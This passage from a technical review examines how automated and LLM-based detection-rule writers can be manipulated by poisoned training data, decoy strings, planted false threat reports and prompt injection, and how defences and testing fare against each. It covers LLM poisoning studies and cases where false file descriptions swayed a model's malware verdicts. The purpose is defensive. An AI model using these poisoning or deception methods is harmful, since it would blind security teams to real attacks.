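A misleading public rule has longer-lasting effects if a model is trained on it. Davaslioglu and Kompella built *Sigma-Hunter* by fine-tuning small language models on 3,635 SigmaHQ rules, which they expanded into 7,663 examples. They discarded rules that were malformed, lacked required fields or had an unsuitable length, but did not test whether the rules detected what their titles described. A well-formatted but misleading rule would therefore have passed, and its influence would have remained in the model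 until somebody retrained it. In the intended workflow, an analyst runs every drafted rule on past data before using it. Nobody has reported an attack of this sort on SigmaHQ, and a single bad rule among thousands may not change a model's behaviour much.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested deliberately corrupted training data on a simpler task, sorting security alerts into malicious and benign. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on 1,000 invented alerts plus 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, mislabelled as benign. In a separate test, both models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. Their accuracy on ordinary alerts was 82.7%, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, so a security team might have thought the models had improved.

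Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret this as a hidden blind spot for one user, but the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the poisoned models called every alert benign. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score about 85% on them. Before training, Qwen3 scored 17.3% and never called one of Alice's alerts benign. That score and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Even Qwen3 trained on clean data dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts. A separate score for malicious alerts from other users would show whether the poisoned models had a blind spot for Alice or had stopped flagging alerts altogether.

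## Which old defences work before the rule is written?

Before a rule is written, a defender can confirm that the malicious examples are real, limit what the rule may depend on, clean the suspicious pool, or find evidence the attacker didn't write. Researchers had tried or recommended all of these by 2008. These defences weren't designed for language models, so most of the modern versions below are inferred from how the old ones worked.

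### Confirming that the examples are malicious

Detectors such as TaintCheck watch the vulnerable program run, which keeps out the fake attacks that noise injection depends on. Newsome and colleagues considered these detectors reliable for this purpose.

Such monitoring does not stop red herrings, as Newsome and colleagues showed by simulating a worm that spread among a million vulnerable machines. The simulated rule writer watched 1,000 internet addresses, recognised every sample of the worm and distributed each new rule instantly. A worm that varied as many bytes as possible infected 4,990 machines before the correct rule stopped it. When the worm also carried 400 red herrings, which its author dropped one at a time, it infected 330,000.

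For malware files, the modern equivalent is a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a sample and records what it does. In the VirusTotal poisoning case, it would have screened out the samples that would not run. It would also help against the imagined fakes in a Larkmoth group, which contain the decoy but never contact the server.

A sandbox gives weaker confirmation than TaintCheck did, because a server takeover is a definite event, while calling a file malicious is a judgement about its behaviour. An attacker could make each fake sample delete a few files, and the sandbox would rightly report it as harmful without showing whether it belongs to the same family as the real samples.

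Malware can also detect a sandbox and stay inactive, so a rule writer who discards every sample that does nothing will discard some real malware. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) presents a framework in which a language model helps write YARA rules that recognise the evasive code and give the sandbox instructions for bypassing it. The framework uses the result of each run to improve the next. It exposed behaviour in known malware families that ordinary sandbox runs had missed. But the model works from material the attacker wrote, so the attacker might be able to mislead this step too.

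Defenders can't run a threat report to check its claims. The closest thing to a verified label is a malware sample or a log that shows the reported behaviour, and with a new threat they may have neither.

### Rules based on what the attack needs

If a rule matches only features that an attack needs, the attacker can't remove any of them to evade it without breaking the attack. Liang and Sekar's *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures* (2005) presented COVERS, a system that came close to producing such rules for attacks on server software.

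COVERS protects a server by placing its code and data at random locations in memory. Most exploits of the time overwrote a pointer, a stored memory address that the program will use later. Randomisation forces the attacker to guess the address, and a wrong guess usually crashes the server. COVERS then finds the corrupted pointer and searches recent inputs for the longest match with the memory around it, which identifies the message that caused the crash and the bytes responsible. It uses a short description of the message format to find which field those bytes were in, and compares that field with the same field in harmless messages.

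In one test, Liang and Sekar attacked a web server through a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library. COVERS traced the crash to a 421-byte message of a type called "Client Master Key". The longest harmless message of that type had been 204 bytes, so COVERS wrote a rule to drop any longer than 420 bytes. The rule had to check the message type because the server accepted longer messages of other types. Across seven attacks on different programs, COVERS produced a working rule from a single sample each time, within ten milliseconds and with no false positives. It slowed the server by less than 10%, whereas TaintCheck slowed programs about tenfold.

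A decoy elsewhere in the message has no effect on such a rule. The attacker can still influence the length limit, which COVERS set just below the length of the attack it had seen. An attacker who padded the first exploits to 2,000 bytes might get a limit of 1,999, then evade it by going back to 421. This is an inference from the rules Liang and Sekar printed, but they did warn that an attacker who misled COVERS about the field involved could cause it to produce an overly specific rule. A limit just above 204 bytes would prevent the padding trick but cause more false alarms.

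In 2006, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, defined the ideal that such systems were approaching. Take a program *P* and a condition *c* that describes the fault, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The inputs that exploit the vulnerability are

*L* = { *x* : running *P* on *x* satisfies *c* }

and a perfect rule flags exactly the inputs in *L* without running *P*. The definition doesn't mention attack samples, so an attacker can't change the right answer by sending misleading ones.

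Practical rules fall short of this. Brumley and colleagues showed that a rule guaranteed to finish its check cannot, in general, avoid both false positives and false negatives, and they chose to accept false negatives. They also needed one exploit to locate the fault, and their prototype mainly analysed the path that exploit took through the program.

Brumley and colleagues generated a rule for a flaw in ATPhttpd, a small web server. An attacker can reach the flaw with either a GET request, which asks for a page, or a HEAD request, which asks only for information about the page. The sample exploit used GET, and the resulting rule let most bytes vary but required GET and a few slashes in fixed positions. As printed, the rule would miss an exploit that used HEAD, so an attacker who supplies the sample chooses which route the rule covers. They also had a method for covering many routes at once,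 but their prototype could do this only on small example programs.

Caballero, Liang and colleagues wrote in 2009 that generated signatures still had limited coverage and that small variations in an exploit could often evade them. Their tool, Elcano, aimed to capture many routes to the same vulnerability in one compact rule. Their rule for the flaw that the Lion worm exploited raised no false alarms on a million requests to a busy domain-name server.

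All of this carries over well to a language model that writes rules against exploits, if the defender has the vulnerable software. The model can propose which parts of a request matter, and the defender can change them one at a time and see whether the attack still works.

Malware need not exploit a vulnerability, so a rule may have to target behaviour that the malware needs for its purpose instead. Ransomware has to read and rewrite many files, and a program that steals passwords has to send them somewhere. Rules about such behaviour still work if the attacker removes a decoy, but they tend to cause more false alarms than a rule that matches an odd string, because legitimate programs such as backup software also read many files.

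A defender can test some strings the same way as parts of an exploit, by blanking them out. If Larkmoth never uses "Copper Lantern 19", a copy with that string blanked out will behave as before, and the rule writer can leave the string out of the rule. The test is inconclusive if Larkmoth sends the string to its server, because the attacker decides how the server replies.

### How many strings a rule requires

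When nobody knows which strings an attack needs, a looser rule can limit the damage. A rule that requires any two of Larkmoth's three strings still catches the malware after its author drops the decoy, while a rule that requires all three misses it.

The looser rule produces more false positives. Suppose that a company scans a million harmless files a day, that "LMHELLO" occurs in 100 of them, and that the decoy, which Larkmoth's author copied from a legitimate program, occurs in 1,000. If the two strings occur independently, about one file in ten million contains both, so the looser rule raises a false alarm roughly every ten days. The strict rule raises none, because the path never occurs in harmless files.

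That looks like a good bargain until the author adds a second decoy from the same legitimate program. There are now four strings to choose from:

| Rule requires | Later Larkmoth sample with no decoys | Legitimate program with both decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | flags | flags wrongly |
| Any two | flags | flags wrongly |
| Any three | misses | passes |
| All four | misses | passes |

No row is right in both columns. Requiring any two strings would now flag the legitimate program 1,000 times a day.

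Suppose an attack needs *n* strings, its author adds *m* decoys, and a rule requires any *k* of all these strings. The rule catches later samples without decoys only if *k* is at most *n*, and it avoids flagging a program that contains all the decoys only if *k* is greater than *m*. A rule of this kind can do both only when there are fewer decoys than needed strings. Larkmoth needs two strings, so two decoys are enough to stop any such rule from doing both.

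One of Polygraph's methods scored each token by how much more often it occurred in the suspicious pool than in the benign pool, multiplied the scores of the tokens in a flow, and flagged the flow if the result passed a threshold. It set the threshold so that no more than a chosen share of flows in the benign pool would pass it. Newsome and colleagues found that this withstood red herrings. Decoys raised the scores of the worm's early samples but didn't change the threshold, so the worm's fixed parts could still pass it on their own. If Polygraph had set the threshold just low enough to catch every sample it had seen, the attacker could have escaped by dropping one decoy. For the same reason, it would be better to set the length limit in COVERS using harmless messages.

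This method is vulnerable to the correlated outlier attack, which uses decoys that do occur in the benign pool. Suppose that 5% of harmless flows contain ten particular tokens, and that each worm sample carries three of the ten, picked at random. Each token then occurs in 30% of worm samples and 5% of harmless flows, so it multiplies a flow's score by six. A harmless flow with all ten scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A worm sample gets only 6³ = 216 from its decoys, multiplied by the score of its fixed parts. If its fixed parts score below about 280,000, the worm sample scores lower than those harmless flows.

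No threshold can then separate the worm from legitimate traffic, so the defender has to either block 5% of legitimate requests or miss the worm entirely. The attacker can't see the benign pool and has to guess which tokens have suitable frequencies, but Newsome and colleagues thought that knowing the network protocol would usually be enough.

Hamsa simply stopped adding tokens to a rule once the rule had few enough false positives. With 400 decoy tokens, each present in 99.5% of samples, its rules built from 100 samples missed 5% of later attacks, while Polygraph's rules that required every shared token missed 70%.

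A language model can write rules in more forms than these systems could. It could require Larkmoth's path together with either the greeting or the decoy. This rule would catch the later samples without flagging the legitimate program, however many decoys Larkmoth's author added to the either/or condition. But the model has to recognise the path as the string Larkmoth needs. If it requires the decoy instead, the rule fails as soon as the author removes the decoy.

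Teams can also require a minimum number of rules to match before raising an alarm. *Trident* suggests treating the number of rules that match a sample as a measure of confidence that it is malware. One rule built on a decoy then does less damage, although a legitimate program that shares several copied phrases with malware could still match enough rules to trigger an alarm.

### Cleaning the suspicious pool

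Polygraph dealt with accidental noise by grouping similar flows and writing a rule for each group. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that grouping can't help against red herrings. Suppose one group of samples shares decoys 1, 2 and 3 and another shares decoys 2, 3 and 4. A single rule for all the samples would require only decoys 2 and 3 along with the worm's fixed parts. Two separate rules would each require three decoys, so together they would catch fewer later attacks.

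Deliberate noise was a greater problem, even for Hamsa. In *LISABETH*, Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) built an attack on the way Hamsa chose tokens. At each step, Hamsa added the token that covered the most suspicious flows while keeping false positives low. The attacker sends real worm samples containing the worm's fixed parts and some decoys, along with fake samples containing only decoys. The decoys then occur in more flows than the fixed parts, so Hamsa picks them first. In a test with 20 decoys, Hamsa wrote one rule, made entirely of decoys, and it missed every new copy of the worm. Hamsa also discarded the flows it had analysed, so it couldn't correct the rule on a later run.

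Cavallaro and colleagues' own system, LISABETH, builds up combinations of tokens instead of committing to one choice at each step. It keeps the combinations that cover enough of the suspicious pool, and publishes one as a rule as soon as its false positives fall below a limit. Every real sample must contain all the fixed parts, so some combination made only of fixed parts should survive. Under the attack that defeated Hamsa, LISABETH always produced at least one such rule. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.095% of harmless flows, which Cavallaro and colleagues considered comparable with Hamsa's rate.

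Their design also includes a filter that accepts only a few flows from each network address, so that one machine can't flood the pool. They switched it off for the test because all their attack traffic came from a single address and the filter would have removed most of it. The result therefore shows how well the method for choosing tokens works without the filter.

The guarantee holds only if the worm has fixed parts, which a malware file may not have, and if those parts occur in a minimum share of the suspicious pool. An attacker who sent hundreds of fakes for each real sample might push that share below the minimum. The filter should make this harder, but it would help less against an attacker who controls many machines.

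By publishing every acceptable combination, LISABETH gains protection against missed attacks but gives up some protection against blocking legitimate traffic. In tests with noise, it produced some unwanted rules from the noise. These rules had few false positives on past traffic, and Cavallaro and colleagues suggested handling them with a list of exceptions. But an allergy attack aimed at strings that legitimate users haven't sent yet would produce the same kind of rule.

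Writing rules from one sample at a time, as *Trident* does, makes a similar trade.

Another way to clean a pool is to measure how each item changes the result. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested this on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled emails, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They first ran a dictionary attack, using spam that contained tens of thousands of common words to make ordinary words look suspicious. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

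The Reject On Negative Impact defence trains the filter with and without each new message and compares the errors. In the experiment, each message went through this comparison five times, with 20 training and 50 test emails each time. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones.

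The test failed against focused attacks, which aim to make the filter block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the email is likely to use. These messages do little harm to the filter's accuracy on emails the defender already has, so the test doesn't detect them. Even when the attacker knew only 30% of the target's words, 300 attack messages changed the filter's verdict on 60% of 20 target emails.

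A team could apply the same test to a language model by having it write a rule with and without each sample or report. The team would need to repeat each run, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The test might reveal an item that makes rules broadly worse, but it would not reveal a red herring. Removing one Larkmoth sample leaves nine with the decoy, and the rule performs just as well on the attacker's samples either way. If the only source is one threat report, the test can't be used, because without the report there would be no rule to compare.

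### Evidence the attacker did not write

Newsome and colleagues recommended learning from malicious samples that do not come from a malicious source. Brumley and colleagues suggested getting such samples by generating new exploits of a known vulnerability, then feeding them to a pattern-based rule writer. The new exploits would lack the attacker's decoys, so tokens that occurred only in the original sample would drop out of the rule.

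Many companies already simulate attacks on their own systems to test whether their monitoring detects them. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, turns the results into Sigma rules. The simulator sends a fixed list of attacks to a test system. Whenever one gets through, a function looks up its category, such as database injection, and fills in one of 23 human-written rule templates. No language model writes the rules, and the same result always produces the same rule.

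The templates describe a class of attack, and the text of the simulated attack never enters the detection logic, so planted text cannot reach the rule's conditions. At most, someone who tampered with a result could make the function select the wrong template.

The rules' coverage was modest. Maiorano tested the rules that look for attacks on chatbots, using harmful prompts that the simulator had not used. The first version looked only for known phrases and matched none of 50 prompts from the AdvBench collection. After Maiorano added broader patterns, the rules matched 30 of the 50 in a simplified test and 15 in a working log-search system. In that system they also matched 7 of 50 prompts from a second collection, HarmBench, and 2 of 26 harmless prompts.

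The 14% on HarmBench is probably the fairer estimate, because Maiorano revised the rules after seeing them fail on AdvBench. The false positive rate of 7.7% is uncertain because it rests on two prompts. Maiorano also chose the harmless prompts to be confusing. The rules for attacks on websites had no comparable test. They raised no false alarms in the log-search system, but only because a conversion problem kept them from matching anything.

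Simulation protects against planted evidence only when the defender chooses what to simulate. Google's rule-writing agent lacks this protection because it bases its synthetic log events on the threat report. A company that simulates only attacks it already understands has this protection, but it won't get a rule for a new family such as Larkmoth. A language model could help by writing more varied simulations of a known technique, which the defender could run on test machines to get genuine logs.

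### Scoring the source

A rule writer that can't check a claim may still be able to judge its source. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts PageRank, Google's link-based ranking method, to collections of threat intelligence. PageRank gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that itself has a high score.

Threat reports rarely cite each other explicitly, so AuthRank infers citations. A language model compares pairs of documents on similar topics and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the discussion in the earlier one. That rating becomes the weight *w* of a link from the later document to the earlier one. The score α of document *i*, in a collection of *n* documents, is then

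α(*i*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵢ / Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ) α(*j*), with β = 0.85.

The sum runs over the documents *j* that link to *i*. Each divides its score among the documents it links to, in proportion to the weights. A document that no other document links to gets only the first term, which is the minimum score.

AuthRank lowers a document's score by one percentage point for each month after a set period, so that old reports don't dominate, and adds the average score of the authors' earlier work. It then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. For each question, the system uses similarity to retrieve twice as many passages as it needs, keeps the half with the highest scores, and shows the scores to the model that writes the answer.

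Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a general question-answering collection, with between one and five false documents planted for each question. It improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The collection records no authors or dates, so this result comes from the inferred citations alone.

They then built a collection of about 300 excerpts on hacking groups and asked five questions, planting ten false passages for each:

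| Question | Planted answer | Best genuine score | Best planted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is CozyBear linked to? | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct (Russia) |
| What kind of organisation is FancyBear? | An independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct (state-sponsored) |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Schools and open-source projects | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct (finance and cryptocurrency) |
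| What does the name Scattered Spider refer to? | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct (a criminal group) |
| What is Scattered Spider's purpose? | Testing companies' security for them | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |

For the last question, the system retrieved only planted passages, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer. Declining is better than repeating a false claim, but a model that declines to write a detection rule leaves the defender without one.

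Another test resembled a first report on a new threat. The researchers wrote a blog post in the name of an invented company's security chief, describing an investigation that found a certain web domain harmless. In the scenario, the attacker had registered the domain for a future attack, so nobody else had written about it. Without AuthRank, this post alone made the model call the domain harmless. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, another document ranked above it, and the model answered that it didn't know.

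Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these are demonstrations on a small collection. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the score. An attacker who did could publish more posts that build on the false report. By the formula, ten posts that nobody else builds on, each linking only to that report, would raise its score, before the adjustments, to 9.5 times the minimum. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small set of verified authors or requiring several authors to agree, but they haven't tested either.

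An honest first report by an unknown researcher has the same problem as a false one, because nobody has built on it yet. Jia and colleagues didn't measure how often AuthRank suppresses such reports. If the first accurate account of Larkmoth came from an unknown blogger, AuthRank would probably rank it low. Author credit helps established companies, but it would also lend weight to a false claim that a trusted company had repeated in good faith. So a low score is a better reason to look for a second source or a sample than to discard the report.

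### Treating text as data

Language models need a defence that the string-counting programs of the 2000s didn't, because a model can follow instructions in the text it reads. Designers therefore try to make it treat samples and reports only as material to analyse. They can mark where the outside text begins and ends and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. They can also have one model, with no access to tools or the rule library, read the text and pass only fixed fields, such as file names and commands, to the model that writes the rule.

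Having the model treat the text it analyses as data addresses prompt injection, including orders to report a file as clean and the fake system messages that SentinelLABS found. It is unclear how well this works for models that write detection rules. It may not help with text about nuclear weapons, because a model might refuse to process the subject anyway.

It also misses plausible lies, because they aren't instructions. When Choi and colleagues hid text in malware, direct instructions changed none of Gemini's verdicts, but a false description of the file changed most of them. The invented blog post in Jia and colleagues' test did advise readers to suppress alerts for the domain. But without AuthRank, the model justified its answer with the post's factual claims that an investigation had cleared the domain, that no antivirus engine flagged it and that nobody had seen suspicious activity.

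Restricting the reading model to fixed fields has the same limit. If a false report says that Larkmoth always starts with `--lantern`, the command-line field will contain `--lantern`, and the rule writer will receive it in the same form as a true option. The verification prompting that Park and colleagues tried could be used here to have the reading model mark each field as confirmed by a sample, confirmed by a log or supported only by the report. If the defender has a sample or a log to check against, the rule writer could then make the confirmed fields compulsory and the others optional.

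## Does testing the finished rule catch manipulation?

Some planted material will get past every defence that acts before drafting, so a team's last protection is to test the finished rule. The team can run it on harmless activity to look for false alarms and on attacks to look for misses. A manipulated rule will still pass both tests if the harmless activity leaves out what the attacker wants the rule to flag and the attacks contain the attacker's decoy.

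### Testing on harmless activity

A benign corpus is a stored collection of harmless files or events. yarGen uses one to filter out harmless strings, but checking strings one at a time is cruder than testing the whole rule. The filter might drop Larkmoth's greeting because a few harmless files contain it, even though a rule that requires both the greeting and the path flags none of them. Scanning an archive of harmless software with the finished rule, as Roth advises, avoids this problem.

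Neither method can find what the corpus doesn't contain. Suppose a rule matches one harmless event in a million, and a team tests it on 100,000 harmless events. The chance of no match is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%, so the rule will probably pass. On a network with 50 million events a day, it will raise about 50 false alarms a day. If a rule writer produces 100 such rules, about 90 will pass and together raise about 4,500 false alarms a day.

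The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this limit. If a test on *n* events finds no matches, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100,000 events, that is one in 33,000, which would still allow up to 1,500 false alarms a day. To be equally confident of fewer than one a day, the team would need to test 150 million events, or three full days of the network's traffic, without a match.

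Even this works only if the test events resemble the events the rule will meet later, and an attacker can choose a target for which they don't. A phrase from accounting software that only one hospital uses might appear in one event in a million across all of a vendor's customers, but all 50 daily alarms would come from that hospital's billing department. A larger corpus helps only if it includes the software, and no corpus includes strings that don't exist yet. Chung and Mok's 2007 allergy attacks exploited that second limit to get past a corpus.

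The test does work well against accidental false positives, though. In *RuleAutoPilot*, Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) had a language model write rules for Suricata, an open-source system that inspects network traffic, from recordings of 1,296 malware samples. Their system loads each rule, replays the malware's own traffic to check that the rule fires, then replays harmless traffic to check that it does not. The last step cut the false positive rate, the share of harmless recordings that set off a rule, from 0.128% to 0.006%. Rehman and colleagues checked the rules and measured the rate on separate recordings, but both sets came from the same collection of ordinary programs.

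When a rule fires on harmless traffic, a repair step has the model narrow it so that it still matches the malware. The easiest way to narrow a rule is to add a condition, and a decoy is ideal for this because it appears in every malware sample and in no harmless traffic. Testing for false alarms could therefore lead the model to add the decoy to a sound rule. This is an inference, since the study did not consider attackers who adapt to the system.

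### Testing on emulated attacks

A test on attacks can use logs from attacks that researchers carry out themselves, as in CTI-REALM, the Microsoft benchmark published in March 2026. Chakraborty and colleagues attacked their own Linux machines, container clusters and cloud accounts, and recorded one to three days of logs from 12 sources, with the attacks mixed into ordinary activity. For each of 50 tasks, an agent looks for a relevant threat report, explores the logs and runs trial queries. It then submits a Sigma rule, a query in KQL (Microsoft's log search language) and the rows the query returned.

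| What earns points | Share of the score | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a relevant report | 12.5% | A language model judges it |
| Naming the ATT&CK techniques | 7.5% | Comparison with an answer key |
| Finding the right log tables | 10% | Comparison with an answer key |
| Running at least two queries that return rows | 5% | Yes or no |
| The KQL query | 50% | Patterns that the returned rows must match |
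| The Sigma rule | 15% | A language model judges it |

The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. It earned 57% of the available points on the query and the Sigma rule alone. The average across all models was 0.585 on Linux and 0.282 on the cloud tasks, which involve several steps spread across different logs. The cloud figure is an average of partial scores, not the share of rules that worked, although a post on Microsoft's community site calls it a "success rate" of 28%.

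Newer models have scored higher. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, October 2026) tested 26 models. The original benchmark gives an agent 70 messages per task and awards nothing if it runs out, so the study raised the limit to 300. The open-weight model GLM-5.3-flash got the highest score, 0.74, although a complete second run scored 0.70. The study also used different judges, so these scores aren't directly comparable with 0.637.

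More important for manipulation, Garg and colleagues found that CTI-REALM never runs the submitted query. It scores the rows that the agent pasted into its answer, and gives full marks if one row matches the answer key. In one task, a row counts if a command shell started one of three clipboard tools. If an attack had used those tools 40 times and the agent's query found only one use, the query would still score 1. Sakana AI, which sells a multi-agent system for cyber defence, describes CTI-REALM as a measure of how well a system turns reports into "working detection rules", but the scoring doesn't establish that the rules work.

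Garg and colleagues therefore ran the queries on the 36 tasks where every reference query returned events. The median model's precision was 0.64 and its recall was 0.74, so a typical model missed about a quarter of the events it should have found. The reference queries had faults too. They found nothing in 16 log tables, although language-model judges found the attack in nine of them.

The score for the Sigma rule would not protect against a decoy. Three-quarters of it depends on specificity, meaning how precisely the rule targets the behaviour and avoids false positives, and a rule that requires "Copper Lantern 19" is extremely specific. The judge agreed closely with human graders on a sample of 20 submissions (a correlation of 0.87), but the humans were grading the same qualities.

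Emulated attacks can also contain misleading details that no attacker planted. The test environment leaves marker strings, account names and IP addresses in the logs, and a rule that requires one of them would detect the emulated attacks but miss real ones. Garg and colleagues told their judges not to require these details in a Sigma rule.

### Which manipulated rules pass

The result depends on where the test attacks came from. Here "fails" means that the test exposes the bad rule:

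| Manipulated Larkmoth rule | Benign corpus | Genuine samples available when the rule was written | Emulation based on the attacker's report | Later samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires the path, the greeting and "Copper Lantern 19" | passes | passes | passes if the report mentions the label | fails once the author drops the label |
| Requires `--lantern`, which appears only in a false report | passes | fails | passes | fails |
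| Flags a phrase from one hospital's accounting program | passes unless the corpus includes that program | passes | passes if the report mentions the phrase | passes while the author keeps the phrase |

A genuine sample contradicts the false report, but an emulation based on that report will include `--lantern`. Chakraborty and colleagues based their attacks on published reports from established companies, so they didn't have this problem.

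One of their experiments suggests that genuine logs could protect an agent from a false report, though nobody has tried giving these agents false reports. They removed five models' tools for reading reports. The total score fell by 0.08 to 0.15, mostly because the models lost the credit for finding a report. On the query and the Sigma rule, scored from 0 to 1, the loss was only 0.01 to 0.07. An agent that can search logs of the real attack apparently gets most of what it needs from them, although each task also began with a short, accurate description of the behaviour to detect.

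### A harmless file that matches

Some teams can't keep live malware on the systems where they test their scanners. *Aray* (Valente, Júnior and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a YARA rule and builds a harmless file that satisfies it. For the Larkmoth rule, this would be a file containing the three strings and no malicious code. A team could upload it to check that the scanner loads the rule, quarantines the file and sends an alert.

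Aray mostly uses ordinary code, which picks out the strings, numbers and positions that a rule requires, then writes a file with each in the right place. When a rule allows many possibilities, a language model may propose a simpler version, such that any file matching it also matches the original. Aray built matching files for 406 of 416 public rules. The other ten used features it didn't support or required something it couldn't construct, such as a file with a specific hash.

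A match proves only that one file satisfies the rule. If a rule required `--lantern`, Aray would build a file containing `--lantern`, and the test would succeed whether or not Larkmoth uses it. Valente and colleagues had a similar problem with simplified rules. Two files passed a scan with those rules because the simplification had lost a condition about where a string must appear. They found the errors when the files failed a scan with the original rules, which the simplification hadn't altered.

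Aray could still help a reviewer see what a loose rule permits. If the Larkmoth rule required any two strings, the tool might build a file with only the greeting and the decoy, which would make the risk of a false positive obvious. Teams should keep such files out of sample-sharing services, though, because they look much like the clean files with fragments of antivirus rules that misled Microsoft's automation in 2013.

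### Rules for email, written by a model and by people

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* compares a model's finished rules with human-written ones on real messages. It tests ADÉ, an agent from the security company Sublime Security that writes rules from one malicious email at a time. Sublime's researchers removed a human-written rule from ADÉ's library, gave the agent an email that the rule would have caught, and asked for a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted over 14 days.

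They scored each rule as the average of two fractions: the share of its matches that were malicious, and the share that were malicious and caught by no other rule. The paper reports results for 11 pairs of rules, three of which appear here:

| Threat | Human rule: malicious / harmless matches | ADÉ's rule: malicious / harmless matches | Human score | ADÉ's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
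| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| All 11 pairs | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 | 0.863 (mean) | 0.828 (mean) |

About 98% of the matches were malicious for both sets of rules, and the mean scores were close, but ADÉ's rules made fewer than a quarter as many correct matches. In the voicemail case, a rule that caught six emails scored higher than one that caught 304. The researchers note that the comparison is uneven, because the people who wrote the other rules had seen many examples of each threat and ADÉ only one.

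A test like this wouldn't expose a red herring, since a rule that depends on one also has few matches and no false alarms. ADÉ tests its drafts on the original email and searches past messages for false positives, and such a rule would pass both checks.

The paper also measures how easily an attacker could evade each rule. It gives a rule penalties for exact matches on details such as IP addresses, domains and file hashes, and credit for conditions that are harder to avoid, such as a sender's reputation or the meaning of a message. With *R* for the credit and *P* for the penalties, the brittleness score is

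*B* = 100 / (1 + e^(*k*(*R*/*P* − *x*₀))),

where *k* and *x*₀ are constants that set the scale. A higher score means a rule that is easier to evade. ADÉ's 11 rules averaged 69.1 and the human rules 68.8.

This score comes from reading the rule, without testing it on any attack, so it can't show whether an attacker needs the features that the rule relies on. A fuzzy match on a decoy phrase would earn credit. In one pair of rules in the paper, ADÉ's version, unlike the human one, required the attachment to contain the recipient's email address, which an attacker could probably leave out. The researchers plan to add tests on automatically altered versions of each threat, which could catch conditions like this one.

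### Testing again on later samples

Testing can reveal a red herring only if it includes samples made after the attacker stops using the decoy. The attacker can wait to do that until the team has finished testing and come to trust the rule.

Repeated tests shorten the time the rule stays broken. The attacker who could force 60 misses by dropping one decoy at a time would need two months if the team retested and repaired the rule daily and more than a year if it did so weekly, but the number of misses would be the same.

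Retesting also requires samples that the rule missed, which have to come from a sandbox, another vendor, an investigation or a second rule built on different features. The need for these samples is a reason to keep overlapping rules, even though Sublime Security's score gives no extra credit for an email that another rule already catches.

A single miss is weak evidence of manipulation, because good rules miss many samples of the malware they were written for. Rehman and colleagues tested the rules for each malware recording on every other recording. Rules written by experts fired on 55% of the other recordings from the same family, and RuleAutoPilot's fired on 58%. If a sound rule misses 45% of new samples, it will miss four in a row by chance about 4% of the time (0.45⁴), assuming the samples are independent. After four misses in a row, it is therefore reasonable to check whether the attacker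 has stopped including a decoy. An attacker could avoid such runs by alternating between samples with and without the decoy, but the rule would then catch some of them.

Retesting on fresh harmless traffic is more useful against allergy attacks. A rule that matches next month's dates passes today's test but fires on harmless traffic when the first of those dates arrives, so a daily test would find it within a day.

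### Trials and staged release

In an alert-only trial, a new rule runs on live events and reports its matches without blocking anything. In the invented case above, the rule that passed a test on 100,000 events would raise about two alerts in its first hour on the full network and about 50 in its first day. Because the trial runs on the customer's own systems, it would also reveal the rule's matches on the hospital's accounting program. A trial also catches faults that a laboratory test misses. Maiorano's rules lost half their matches in a working log system, partly because of how conversion software handled word boundaries.

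At Sublime Security, a match normally triggers further checks by a person or a model and doesn't lead to any action by itself. This limits the damage from a false positive, but a noisy rule can still overwhelm the analysts who do the checking. Rehman and colleagues compared two systems built on Claude Opus 5. Rules from Claude Code, a general coding agent, matched 11 times as many connections as the expert rules did, while RuleAutoPilot's matched 1.5 times as many.

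An alert-only trial does nothing to expose a red herring, because a rule that misses attacks raises no alerts.

Staged release sends a rule to a small group of machines first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This can prevent outages like the one on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty content update, a file that tells its software which behaviour to look for. The software crashed when it read the file, and Windows crashed too. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines needed repair by hand.

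CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because of a bug, and the company didn't release this type of update in stages. If the first stage had been 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the failures would have been obvious before the next stage began. CrowdStrike later said it would introduce staged releases, starting with a small group.

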